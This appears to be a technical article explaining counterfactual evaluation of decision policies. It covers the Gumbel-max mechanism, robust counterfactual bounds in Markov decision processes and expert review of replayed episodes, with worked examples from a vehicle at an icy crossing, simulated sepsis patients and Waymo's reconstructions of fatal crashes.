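One way to produce these probabilities is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and draw a random point. Suppose the original action led to outcome 2. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the other action, outcome 2 covers 0 to 0.25 and outcome 3 covers 0.25 to 0.50, so the same point would have given outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the point lies in the same range, but the other action would have led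 to outcome 4. If outcome 3 is a collision and outcome 4 is a safe crossing, the order alone determines whether the other action would have been safe.

The first answer is odd because it turns outcome 2 into outcome 3, even though the change of action left outcome 2 equally likely and made outcome 3 less likely. Oberst and Sontag exclude such results with a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, outcome j could have replaced it only if the change of action multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example, only outcome 4 has a larger factor than outcome 2, so the result would have been 2 or 4. With just two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

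Stability is a requirement the modeller imposes, and experiments generally can't verify it. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) describes a special class of models in which experiments can.

### The Gumbel-max mechanism

Stability still leaves several answers open when there are more than two outcomes, so Oberst and Sontag propose a specific mechanism that satisfies it. Each possible outcome j gets a score, and the outcome with the highest score happens:

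score of j = log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j under the action taken, and uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each outcome. The numbers gⱼ follow the standard Gumbel distribution, so the mechanism selects each outcome j with probability pⱼ. It can therefore reproduce any transition probabilities over a finite set of states.

To sample a counterfactual outcome, the evaluator proceeds as follows.

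1. Draw the winning score from the standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the outcome that actually happened.
2. For every other outcome j, draw a score from the Gumbel distribution shifted by log pⱼ, allowing only values below the winning score.
3. Subtract log pⱼ from each score. The remainders are the noise values gⱼ, now consistent with what happened.
4. Add to each gⱼ the logarithm of that outcome's probability under the other action. The outcome with the highest new score is the counterfactual one.
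5. Repeat many times and count how often each outcome wins.

The evaluator could instead draw all the noise from scratch and keep only the draws that reproduce the recorded outcome. This is simpler, but for an accident with a probability of one in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 draws to get one usable draw.

In an episode with many steps, each step has its own noise. The evaluator infers that noise from the recorded transition and applies it to the state the counterfactual branch has reached at that step. The branch follows the record exactly until the actions differ.

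In the four-outcome example, the Gumbel-max mechanism keeps outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and changes it to outcome 4 with probability 0.23. Ordering the outcomes 1, 2, 4, 3 also satisfies the stability condition for these two actions, but makes outcome 4 certain. In the crossing example, which has only two outcomes, Gumbel-max gives the same answer as monotonicity, a 1/3 probability that braking would have failed. If the model's state leaves out the ice, Gumbel-max also gives the same wrong answer as monotonicity for swerving.

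Oberst and Sontag state that no data can distinguish their mechanism, Gumbel-max, from others with the same transition probabilities. When they published it in 2019, they knew of no other mechanism that satisfied stability and could reproduce any discrete distribution. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that later work found others. Gumbel-max is the only candidate if we also assume that the probabilities have the form language models use to choose the next word, and that each outcome's score is a fixed part plus independent noise. That assumption fits some models of choice, but it is not obvious that a comparison of scores determines how a car skids.

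In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom and colleagues (2021) propose a wider family of mechanisms and train the choice among them, for example to minimise the variance of the estimated effect of an action. This makes the estimates steadier, which is useful for averages, but it gives no reason to believe the answer for a single crash, because a mechanism can produce steady estimates that are wrong. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) observe that many methods for computing counterfactuals in reinforcement learning still fix one mechanism, typically Gumbel-max, and they instead calculate bounds over all compatible mechanisms.

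Continuous measurements sometimes make it easier to determine what would have happened. If a gust adds 1 m/s to the vehicle's speed whatever the action, the evaluator can subtract the predicted speed from the observed speed and add the difference to the prediction for braking. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) notes that data identify every counterfactual in a linear system. In other systems, a single answer requires strong assumptions, such as monotonicity, according to *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026). A log that contains only "crash" or "no crash" omits the speed measurement the evaluator would need to calculate the gust's effect.

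### Dawid's objection

In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), Dawid objected that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test the modelling assumptions behind it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactual arguments unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of an action. He also held that models no observation can distinguish should lead to the same conclusions. The four rows for the crossing violate this principle because they fit the same data but give different answers about the crash. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he complains that people who think they have an answer are "just getting out some arbitrary assumptions" they put in.

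The case against using counterfactuals to choose actions is strong. Whether the vehicle should brake on its next approach depends only on the probability of a crash, which is 0.30 if it keeps speed and 0.10 if it brakes. Suppose a developer instead counts every newly caused crash as four times as bad as an averted crash is good. Over 1,000 approaches with maximal overlap, braking averts 200 crashes and causes none, so the rule favours braking. With no overlap, braking averts 300 and causes 100, which count as 400, so the rule favours keeping speed, which leads to 300 crashes instead of 100. The decision then depends on an overlap that no experiment can measure. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about treatments, showing that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by a counterfactual criterion will in general lead to more deaths. Dawid and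 Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided".

Pearl replied that some of the assumptions, including monotonicity, are testable, and that counterfactuals lead to predictions. If aspirin cured a person's headache, it should also help with that person's next one. Researchers could test this by following people through repeated headaches, provided that their characteristics stay the same. The equivalent test at the crossing is to send a second vehicle down the same road a minute later and have it brake. This tests the part of the noise that lasts, such as the ice, but it can't show whether braking would have failed in the gust, which has passed. Tian and Pearl state that the noise has to stay constant, which is reasonable for a device with fixed but unknown properties and much less so for an economy.

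Pearl also argued that Dawid's warning is self-defeating. If a conclusion has no practical consequences, a wrong assumption is harmless, and if it has consequences, they will reveal the mistake. But this overlooks decisions about blame, such as a court's finding that braking would have prevented a crash. That finding can cost somebody a great deal of money, and later events may never show that it was wrong.

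Pearl also argues that real decisions usually follow some observation, and that the decision-maker should use it. A driver who has just skidded and has to cross the same stretch of road again should take the skid into account. A fresh-draw probability can also account for the skid if the recorded state includes it. Tian and Pearl make a similar concession about a patient who has so far survived without a drug, saying that the right experiment would be a trial on patients with that same history.

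*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sensibly accepts Dawid's claim that the joint distribution of the two outcomes cannot be tested, but rejects it for the distribution of each outcome by itself. At the crossing, data can test the totals of 300 and 100 crashes but not the number of repeated crashes, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* adds that we have to analyse counterfactuals to find out which are testable and what it would take to test the rest.

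Dawid accepted some counterfactual questions. Even in 2000, as Pearl's reply notes, he considered it valid and important to ask whether aspirin had cured a headache. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. In an individual case, everybody may agree that the woman took the drug and developed the disease, but still be uncertain whether one led to the other. Dawid and Musio conclude that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting what an action will do but necessary for attributing an outcome to it. Further information can reduce the arbitrariness that remains but generally cannot remove it, much as knowing the road surface narrowed the range from 0–0.33 to 0.20–0.33.

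Researchers also disagree about whether the noise exists at all. Pearl treats chance, outside quantum mechanics, as ignorance of the exact conditions, so a complete description would fix the outcome of either action. Dawid denies that adding unobserved variables always turns a probabilistic model into a meaningful deterministic one. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) builds on Dawid's criticism and develops a way to define counterfactuals even where no realistic deterministic model exists.

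### When a simulator settles the question

In a simulator, the function f is program code and the noise is stored numbers, so an evaluator can restore both instead of inferring the noise or assuming a mechanism. Rerunning the simulation with braking then shows whether braking would have prevented the simulated crash.

The answer to what would have happened is most informative when the simulator fixes the uncertain conditions before the agent acts and calculates everything else from them. Buesing and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles work this way, because the initial layout determines the result of every sequence of moves. A driving simulator comes close if it sets road friction and the other cars' arrival times in advance, then applies the laws of mechanics.

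Other simulators draw the next state from a list of probabilities. A common method is to draw one random number and go down the list until the running total exceeds it, which is the same as Oberst and Sontag's line from 0 to 1. What would have happened then depends on the order in which the programmer listed the outcomes. An evaluator can check for this by reordering the list and running both branches again, using only random numbers that still reproduce the recorded episode. If the verdict on braking changes, the original verdict depended on the order of the list.

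Restoring a simulator's noise is not enough to evaluate a crash on a real road, because the simulator never stored the real noise. The evaluator has to infer the real conditions from evidence and rely on the simulator's mechanism being correct. Davis had skid marks and the well-understood mechanics of braking. A simulator that only matches how often cars crash would give an equally definite answer without such justification.

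## Bounds that hold for every causal mechanism the data allow

An evaluator who cannot justify a single mechanism can report the range of answers given by all the mechanisms the data allow. For a single choice with two outcomes, that range follows from the two crash rates. The range is harder to compute for a whole episode, because each step can lead to many states, and a path that differs from the recorded one soon reaches states the vehicle never visited. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute a range for every transition and then find the policy with the best guaranteed result. They first released the method in February 2025 and extended it in October 2026 to transition probabilities estimated from data.

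### Listing the mechanisms

However complicated the noise is, its value at one step only determines which next state follows each combination of state and action. An evaluator can therefore replace each value with a table of those next states. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many tables, and a mechanism assigns a probability to each one. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim proved in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) that such a finite list can represent every counterfactual distribution over discrete variables. At the crossing, the tables for keeping speed and braking correspond to the four groups of approaches described earlier.

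The counterfactual probability of a transition is then a ratio:

counterfactual probability = (total probability of the tables that contain both the recorded transition and the alternative one) / (probability of the recorded transition)

Its limits are the smallest and largest values it can take when the table probabilities reproduce the known transition probabilities. Linear programming, a standard way of optimising under linear constraints, can find these limits in principle, but there are far too many tables for this to be practical. A model with S states and A actions has S^(S×A) tables, so a 4 × 4 grid with four possible moves has 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷.

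Lally and colleagues prove that nobody has to solve this problem, because the limits depend only on the probabilities for the recorded state and action and for the alternative state and action. Any solution for those two extends to the rest of the model, since the evaluator can split each table's probability among more detailed tables without disturbing the part already solved. Let p be the probability of the recorded transition and r the fresh-draw probability of the alternative one. Without further assumptions,

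lower limit = max(0, (r − (1 − p)) / p)

upper limit = min(1, r / p)

For the crash at the crossing, p is 0.30 and r is 0.10, so the bounds are again 0 and 1/3. If the branch repeats the recorded action in the recorded state, the next state is certain to be the recorded one, so no formula is needed.

These limits are often useless for accidents, because accidents tend to be improbable and a small p makes the range wide. If the recorded transition had a probability of 1%, the range is 0 to 1 for every alternative transition with a fresh-draw probability between 1% and 99%. With a few such steps, the range for the episode covers almost every possible result.

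### Two assumptions that narrow the limits

The method therefore keeps two assumptions. One is Oberst and Sontag's counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can change only to one whose probability the new action multiplied by a larger factor. The other is a condition that Lally and colleagues call counterfactual monotonicity. It differs from the earlier assumption that one action is never worse than another, and it has two parts:

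- The next state that actually followed is at least as probable in the counterfactual as on a fresh draw.
- A next state that could have followed the recorded action, but did not, is at most as probable as on a fresh draw.

For braking at the crossing, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The upper limit for a crash is still 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33.
2. Braking multiplies the probability of a crash by 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 and the probability of no crash by 0.90 / 0.70 = 1.29. The second factor is larger, so stability allows the crash to change into a safe crossing.
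3. Because a crash did happen, monotonicity puts the counterfactual probability of a crash at 0.10 or more.

The range is now 0.10 to 0.33. It excludes the earlier case of no overlap and includes the 0.25 that came from inferring the ice.

Earlier, with two outcomes, stability was enough to give exactly 1/3. The range here is wider because the method imposes stability only for the outcome that occurred, so braking could still cause crashes on approaches that were safe at speed. Ruling out those crashes as well would narrow the range to the single value 1/3.

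Lally and colleagues add monotonicity because stability sometimes doesn't narrow the bounds. In their example, the recorded transition had a probability of 0.4, and two other next states had 0.3 each. From a different starting state, only those two can follow, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. With or without stability, the counterfactual probability of each can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max mechanism gives 0.35 and 0.65, although the recorded transition seems to contain no evidence for preferring either state. Under monotonicity, the counterfactual probabilities can't exceed 0.4 and 0.6, and since they must add up to 1, they equal those values.

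But the assumptions can also exclude the truth, as swerving shows:

| Action instead of keeping speed | Crash probability, no assumptions | With both assumptions | Inferred from the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 to 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Swerve | 0 to 1 | exactly 1 | 0.24 |

For swerving, the crash cannot become a safe crossing under the stability assumption, so the range shrinks to the same wrong answer that ordinary monotonicity gave earlier. This again happens because the recorded state omits the ice. A reader who saw only the narrow range would mistake it for certainty, so an evaluator should report the bounds with and without the assumptions. This is easy to do because either assumption can be dropped from the formulas.

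In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) object to stability for a different reason. Suppose untreated patients have a "bad", "better" or "best" outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and treated patients with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. One untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anybody worse. Stability still allows this patient's outcome under treatment to be "bad", because the treatment left the probability of "bad" unchanged and lowered that of "better". Monotonicity would cap the probability of a "bad" outcome for this patient at 0.2 but would not exclude it. When such knowledge exists, it is better to add it directly as a constraint, as Haugh and Singal do.

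### From single transitions to an episode

A decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. An interval decision process has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability instead of a single value. Lally and colleagues build one for each recorded episode, with separate limits at every time step because each step has its own recorded transition. Once a branch changes an action, its transition probabilities are ranges.

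They then look for the policy with the best worst case, working backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. At the step before, take each state and action and find the lowest expected value that the ranges allow. To do this, give every next state its lower limit, then assign the remaining probability to the worst next states first, up to their upper limits.
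3. Add the immediate reward, and keep the action with the highest total.
4. Repeat for the previous step until the start.

In one line, with t for the time step:

value(state, t) = max over actions of min over allowed probabilities of [reward + expected value at t + 1]

The result is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains for interval models in general. If a crash scores −100 and a safe crossing scores 0, the worst-case expected reward is −33 for braking and −100 for repeating the original action. Because this bound is on expected reward, a branch with a good worst case can still end in a crash.

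The range usually widens as the episode gets longer. Suppose the recorded event is a skid instead of a crash, with the same probabilities, and the vehicle skids at three crossings in a row. If it had braked each time, the probability of a skid at any one crossing would lie between 0.10 and 0.33. The probability of at least one skid would lie between 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 and 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70, a range almost twice as wide.

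Neither assumption narrows the bounds once a branch reaches a state and action that share no possible next state with the recorded ones. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) suggests considering only branches on which the recorded episode still has some influence within a chosen number of steps. This restriction keeps the answer tied to the recorded episode, but it can exclude a branch that would have avoided the accident.

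The worst-case calculation also picks the mechanism separately at each step. If the real mechanism stays the same throughout, some of the resulting combinations are impossible, so the range is wider than necessary. Haugh and Singal avoid this by optimising over the whole episode at once, with the same mechanism at every step. In their example, a woman died of breast cancer after an insurer wrongly refused to pay for her scans, and they ask whether the scans would have saved her. Unlike Lally and colleagues' model, theirs also allows the true stage of the cancer to be hidden.

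These bounds can take a long time to compute. With seven states and seven possible observations, the problem could have more than 10⁴¹ variables. Haugh and Singal cut this to 16,124 by leaving out impossible transitions, and episodes of ten periods then took about two hours on average.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

So far, the transition probabilities have been treated as known exactly. In the October 2026 extension, Lally and colleagues estimate them from recorded episodes and put a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval around each. This method computes the interval directly from the binomial distribution, so it doesn't need a large sample. To be 90% confident that every interval contains the true probability, they divide the permitted 10% error equally among the uncertain transitions.

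Suppose the log contains 1,000 approaches at speed, with 300 crashes, and 1,000 with braking, with 100 crashes. There are four uncertain transitions, a crash and a safe crossing for each action, so each interval needs 97.5% confidence. The crash probability then lies between 0.268 and 0.334 at speed, and between 0.080 and 0.123 under braking. The counterfactual upper limit is the highest value for braking divided by the lowest for speed, 0.123 / 0.268 = 0.46, and the lower limit is 0.08. Sampling error widens the range from 0.10–0.33 to 0.08–0.46.

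If all the estimated intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the counterfactual limits must contain the true counterfactual probabilities, because the limits cover every model within the intervals. The limits therefore also hold with at least 90% confidence. This confidence accounts only for sampling error, so the limits may be wrong if stability or monotonicity is false, or if a hidden factor influenced the logged actions.

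The bounds can still be too wide to be useful when unsafe events are rare. If keeping speed led to one crash in 1,000 approaches and braking led to none, the lowest plausible crash probability at speed is about 0.00001 and the highest under braking is about 0.004. With these values, the bounds on the counterfactual probability are practically 0 and 1.

Lally and colleagues also set a minimum probability for every possible transition, because the formulas divide by the probability of the recorded one. They used 0.01 in most experiments and 0.0001 in a medical one, where the rarest transitions have about that probability. Anyone evaluating accidents would have to choose the minimum carefully, because if the true probability of a crash were one in 1,000, a minimum of 0.01 would exclude it from the crash's interval.

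### The fewest changes that guarantee a better outcome

A developer who wants to know what went wrong would rather see one changed action than a completely different drive. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez had already searched for better action sequences in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), but only under the Gumbel-max mechanism. The goal of the extension is to find a *minimal robust counterfactual intervention*, the policy that changes the fewest recorded actions while keeping the worst-case expected reward above a chosen threshold.

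To find the smallest number of changes that reaches the threshold, Lally and colleagues add a counter to the state for the changes still available. Each action that differs from the one recorded at that time step uses up one change, and when none are left, the branch has to repeat the recorded actions. They solve the problem for zero changes, one, two and so on, and take the first number that reaches the threshold.

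Suppose the threshold at the crossing is an expected reward of −40. With exact probabilities, braking has a worst case of −33, so a single change is enough. With the estimates from 2,000 approaches, the worst case is −46, and the evaluator can no longer guarantee that braking would have met the threshold. More data would settle this question. At a threshold of −30, more data wouldn't help, because the remaining uncertainty is about the mechanism.

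The count of changes depends on timing as well as on the decisions, so a small delay can look like a large intervention. Suppose a vehicle turns left at second 4 of the recorded drive, but in the branch it brakes first and reaches the turning a second late. Turning left at second 4 would count as unchanged, even though the vehicle would leave the road. Going straight on at second 4 and turning left at second 5 would count as two further changes.

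These interventions resemble what philosophers and computer scientists call actual causes. Informally, a set of actions is an actual cause of an outcome if changing all of them, while keeping the other actions as recorded, would have changed the outcome, and changing only some of them would not have. To check this, an evaluator needs the true mechanism and the exact noise, which together determine a single alternative course of events. Lally and colleagues know neither, so they require the improvement to hold on average under every mechanism within the limits.

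A minimal intervention differs from an actual cause in two other ways. It always has the smallest number of changes, whereas an actual cause can consist of two actions even if changing a different single action would also have prevented the accident. It is also a policy, so the action it changes may depend on the state that the branch has reached.

### What the ranges look like in practice

The main test environment, GridWorld, is a 4 × 4 grid with a fire in the middle. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets 100 points for reaching the bottom right corner, with smaller rewards for getting closer. Entering the fire loses the agent 100 points and ends the episode. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 in the easier version and 0.4 in the harder one, and otherwise goes in a random direction.

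To check that the limits are correct, Lally and colleagues recorded 100 episodes of a mediocre policy and computed what a better policy would have earned in each. The limits, averaged over the episodes, should contain the better policy's true expected reward.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Easier GridWorld (true value 333) | Harder GridWorld (true value −40.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 episodes | 183 to 398 | −284 to 144 |
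| 100,000 episodes | 228 to 392 | −232 to 125 |
| 1,000,000 episodes | 241 to 389 | −221 to 119 |
| Exact | 249 to 387 | −192 to 102 |

All the ranges contain the true value, but most of their width would remain even with unlimited data. In the easier version, the range is 164 points wide with 100,000 episodes and still 138 points wide with exact probabilities. In the harder version, even with exact probabilities, the range includes both very bad and rather good results for the better policy. An evaluator needs such ranges only for single episodes, because the transition probabilities determine the average across episodes.

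For the next test, the researchers derived policies for 100 recorded episodes and computed each policy's worst-case reward over all counterfactual models compatible with the true transition probabilities. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid with holes, and in Aircraft, it has to avoid another plane. "Best possible" is the policy derived from the exact probabilities, while the other two use probabilities estimated from 100,000 episodes.

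| Environment | Best possible | Lally and colleagues' limits | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, easier | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, harder | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Estimating the probabilities took very little computation except in Aircraft, which has many more states. The robust policies' advantage over the Gumbel-max policies is to be expected, because they maximise a worst case and the test measures a worst case, so only the size of the gap is informative. The set of models used for the test also excludes the Gumbel-max mechanism wherever it violates monotonicity, as it does in the example with 0.35 and 0.65. If the true mechanism were Gumbel-max, a policy designed for it could well do better. In the first paper's experiments, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average on one sepsis episode that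 ended in disaster, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

The first paper also tests how much the two assumptions matter. In the harder GridWorld they reduced the average width of the limits from 0.646 to 0.552, and in the simulated sepsis patients only from 0.140 to 0.138. Without them, the worst-case values of the robust policies fell slightly in most environments and more in Aircraft, from −104 to −187, but stayed above those of Gumbel-max. The example in which the range shrinks from 0–1 to a single number is therefore not typical. In environments like these, an evaluator who doubts the assumptions can drop them without losing much.

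One GridWorld episode, in which the agent walked into the fire, illustrates minimal interventions. With one change allowed, the policy alters the agent's second move and sends it back towards the start. Most branches then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. With two changes allowed, the policy instead alters the move that led into the fire, and over 60% of the branches reach the goal, even under the least favourable probabilities. The number of changes, and which actions they alter, therefore depend on the outcome the evaluator wants. The single change that avoids the fire isn't to the move that led into it, so a minimal intervention isn't a reliable list of the agent's mistakes. Policies based on Gumbel-max often seemed to need fewer changes than the robust ones, so their predicted improvement might not have happened under another causal mechanism.

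### What the guarantee costs

The formulas require a finite list of states. A vehicle's position and speed are continuous, so an evaluator would have to divide them into cells, and if the cells are coarse, the same recorded transition could represent very different situations. The experiments also assume that the evaluator knows which transitions are possible. If the model of the crossing omits the car behind, the bounds for braking will not account for a rear-end collision, however much data there is.

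The method also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at other steps, so it does not use a skid as evidence about the next stretch of road unless the recorded state includes the road surface. Lally and colleagues leave hidden factors, partly observed states and continuous states to future work.

The extension's bounds are deliberately cautious. They treat each transition separately, so the worst case can combine probabilities that no single model would produce. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of a drone flying between two obstacles. The wind may push it into the left obstacle or the right one, but a worst case computed separately for each transition can include both.

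Some of the lower limits are also looser than necessary, because computing the exact ones requires an extra optimisation. Using the exact limits changed at most 4.4% of the transitions in any environment and had little effect on the policies, but for the sepsis patients it took about 24 minutes per episode instead of two. The looser limits are safe for an evaluator who wants to guarantee an improvement, since they can only make the method require more changes than necessary. They are less suitable for showing that an accident was unavoidable, because a better action may have existed under the true mechanism even if no policy passes the threshold in the worst case.

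## Screening a policy before deployment

Before releasing a new policy, a developer can ask experts to examine individual replayed episodes and judge whether the predicted change in outcome is believable. The developer can also set a limit on the accident rate and reject any policy whose replay estimate exceeds it.

### Expert review of simulated patients

In 2019 Oberst and Sontag tried expert review on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose). At every step the clinician can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal, and is discharged once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. Discharge scores 1 and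 death scores −1. If neither happens within 20 steps, the episode ends with a score of 0.

The log contained 1,000 patients treated by a simulated clinician that followed the best policy for the full simulator but deviated from it at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag then deleted glucose and diabetes from the log, fitted a model to the remaining data, and computed the best policy for that model. They expected this policy to be worse than the clinician's and wanted to see whether an evaluation would reveal it.

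Standard off-policy evaluation did not. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions of the whole experiment, with the range that covers 95% of them.

| Policy and method | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, observed | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| Learned policy, importance sampling on the same patients | 0.61 | −0.42 to 0.99 |
| Learned policy, importance sampling on new patients | 0.32 | −0.92 to 0.99 |
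| Learned policy, predicted by the fitted model | 0.81 | 0.57 to 0.96 |
| Learned policy, true score | −0.27 | −0.59 to 0.05 |

Importance sampling's results were at least erratic enough that a careful evaluator would distrust them, whereas the model's predictions were consistently far too high. Even with the full state, the model predicted 0.58 for a policy whose true score was −0.19, so the missing variables don't fully explain the error. A thousand patients are probably too few to learn the transitions between 1,440 states.

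The counterfactual estimate, which used five branches per patient and the Gumbel-max mechanism, was about as optimistic as the model's prediction. This is expected, because the two agree on average even when the model is wrong.

Inspecting individual cases exposed the fault. Oberst and Sontag sorted the patients into nine groups by recorded outcome (death, discharge or neither) and by the most common outcome in the five branches under the learned policy. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would have been discharged under the learned policy. A clinician can check each of these predictions against the patient's full medical record, which contains facts the model was not given.

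In the published example, the learned policy first makes a different choice at step 2, and all five branches end in a quick discharge. But the record shows dangerously low glucose at several steps where the learned policy would have stopped treatment. Glucose problems are fairly rare and the fitted model could not represent them, so in the model, stopping treatment usually led to discharge if the other three vital signs were normal. The learned policy exploited this error.

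Counterfactual branches suit this kind of review better than fresh simulations. Oberst and Sontag give the example of a patient who reacts badly to an antibiotic. If a new policy prescribes the same antibiotic, a fresh simulation may show the infection clearing up, which would make the policy look better even though it made the same decision. A counterfactual branch keeps the drug reaction, so the reviewer sees only the effects of different decisions.

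The experiment shows that the review can work, but not how often it would, because Oberst and Sontag had planted the fault and knew where to look. *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (Oberst, 2019) also applies the procedure to real hospital data and a published sepsis policy. The review can succeed only if the reviewers know something that the model leaves out. At the crossing, footage from the vehicle's camera might show the ice, but a reviewer with only the log used by the model would find nothing wrong.

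Sorting episodes by their most common outcome also hides rare accidents. Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 approaches at speed, infers the ice conditions from each outcome, and runs five branches of each approach in which the vehicle brakes. Of the 700 approaches that were safe at speed, 25 should now end in a crash. But each of the 700 has only a 3.6% chance of crashing in any one branch, so a crash is almost never the most common of its five outcomes. The sorted table would probably show no new crashes. Evaluators should therefore count branches and use the groups only to choose cases for review.

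### A limit on simulated collisions

In 2020, Hart and Knoll used a pass threshold to determine whether a learned policy could stay in control of a merging vehicle. Their test runs while the vehicle is driving, but a developer could apply the same kind of rule to a whole policy before release.

1. Copy the current traffic situation into a simulator.
2. Pick one of the nearest vehicles and replace its behaviour with a constant acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². The substitute ignores everything around it.
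3. Simulate one second with the learned policy in control, and note whether there is a collision.
4. Repeat this for each nearby vehicle and each substitute behaviour. Four vehicles and three behaviours make 12 simulations.
5. If the share of simulations with a collision is above the threshold, hand control to a conventional lane-following program. Otherwise, let the learned policy drive.

With a threshold of zero, the learned policy drove 76% of the time, and the vehicle reached its goal in 99.8% of episodes and never collided. As Hart and Knoll raised the threshold, the learned policy drove more often, collisions became more frequent and the success rate fell sharply. Without any test, the vehicle reached its goal in 32% of episodes and collided in 48%.

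This is a large improvement, but each threshold had only 250 episodes, so the true collision rate could be as high as about 1.2% even where no collisions occurred. The experiment also has no runs in which the lane-following program drives all the time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that program. If it did equally well alone, there would be no reason to use the learned policy.

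The share of simulated collisions isn't the probability of a collision, because it counts all the substitute behaviours equally, however likely they are. If the learned policy always hit the car ahead when that car braked, but avoided a collision in the other 11 cases, the share would be 8%. A threshold of 10% would let that policy drive, even though cars ahead often brake. A threshold of zero avoids this problem.

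One second may be long enough for merging, where vehicles move in the same direction at similar speeds. At the blocked crossing, the vehicle has to start braking more than a second ahead even on a dry road, so the test would detect the collision only when it was too late to stop.

### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

The robotaxi company Waymo has tested its software on reconstructions of real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They kept the 72 that met their conditions, which included having usable records and taking place on mapped roads with a speed limit of 45 mph or less. The researchers all worked for Waymo, but an outside firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for.

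The software then replaced one of the original drivers. Because it obeys speed limits, it would often have reached the crash site too late to meet the other vehicle if it had taken over from a speeding driver earlier on the road. The researchers therefore timed its approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and started it far enough back that the other vehicle was out of range of its sensors. The other driver never took evasive action, even if the real one had. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

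In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and in 39 it replaced a driver who had to respond.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started it | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who responded | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind. In the four less severe crashes, another vehicle turned left across the car's path. In one of these, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

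The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the study selects cases in which a human driver failed and then compares the software with that driver, with no other baseline. The original drivers had drifted out of their lane, run red lights or turned without a sufficient gap, and an ordinary attentive driver would presumably have avoided most of these crashes too.

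*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) uses a tougher comparison, a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the hazard. In 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver. A difference of two collisions is too small to show that the software is better at avoiding them, so the injury estimates are the main evidence for an advantage. The 16 conflicts match the 2021 results, in which the software avoided 12 crashes by an emergency manoeuvre and made four less severe. The 2026 paper therefore probably analyses the same simulations, which would make it weak evidence about the current software.

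### A disputed comparison in Santa Monica

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness* explains that the model driver begins each conflict in the situation the software's driving created, so the comparison covers only the last-moment response. This limit mattered in January 2026, when a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, whereas the company's model of a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

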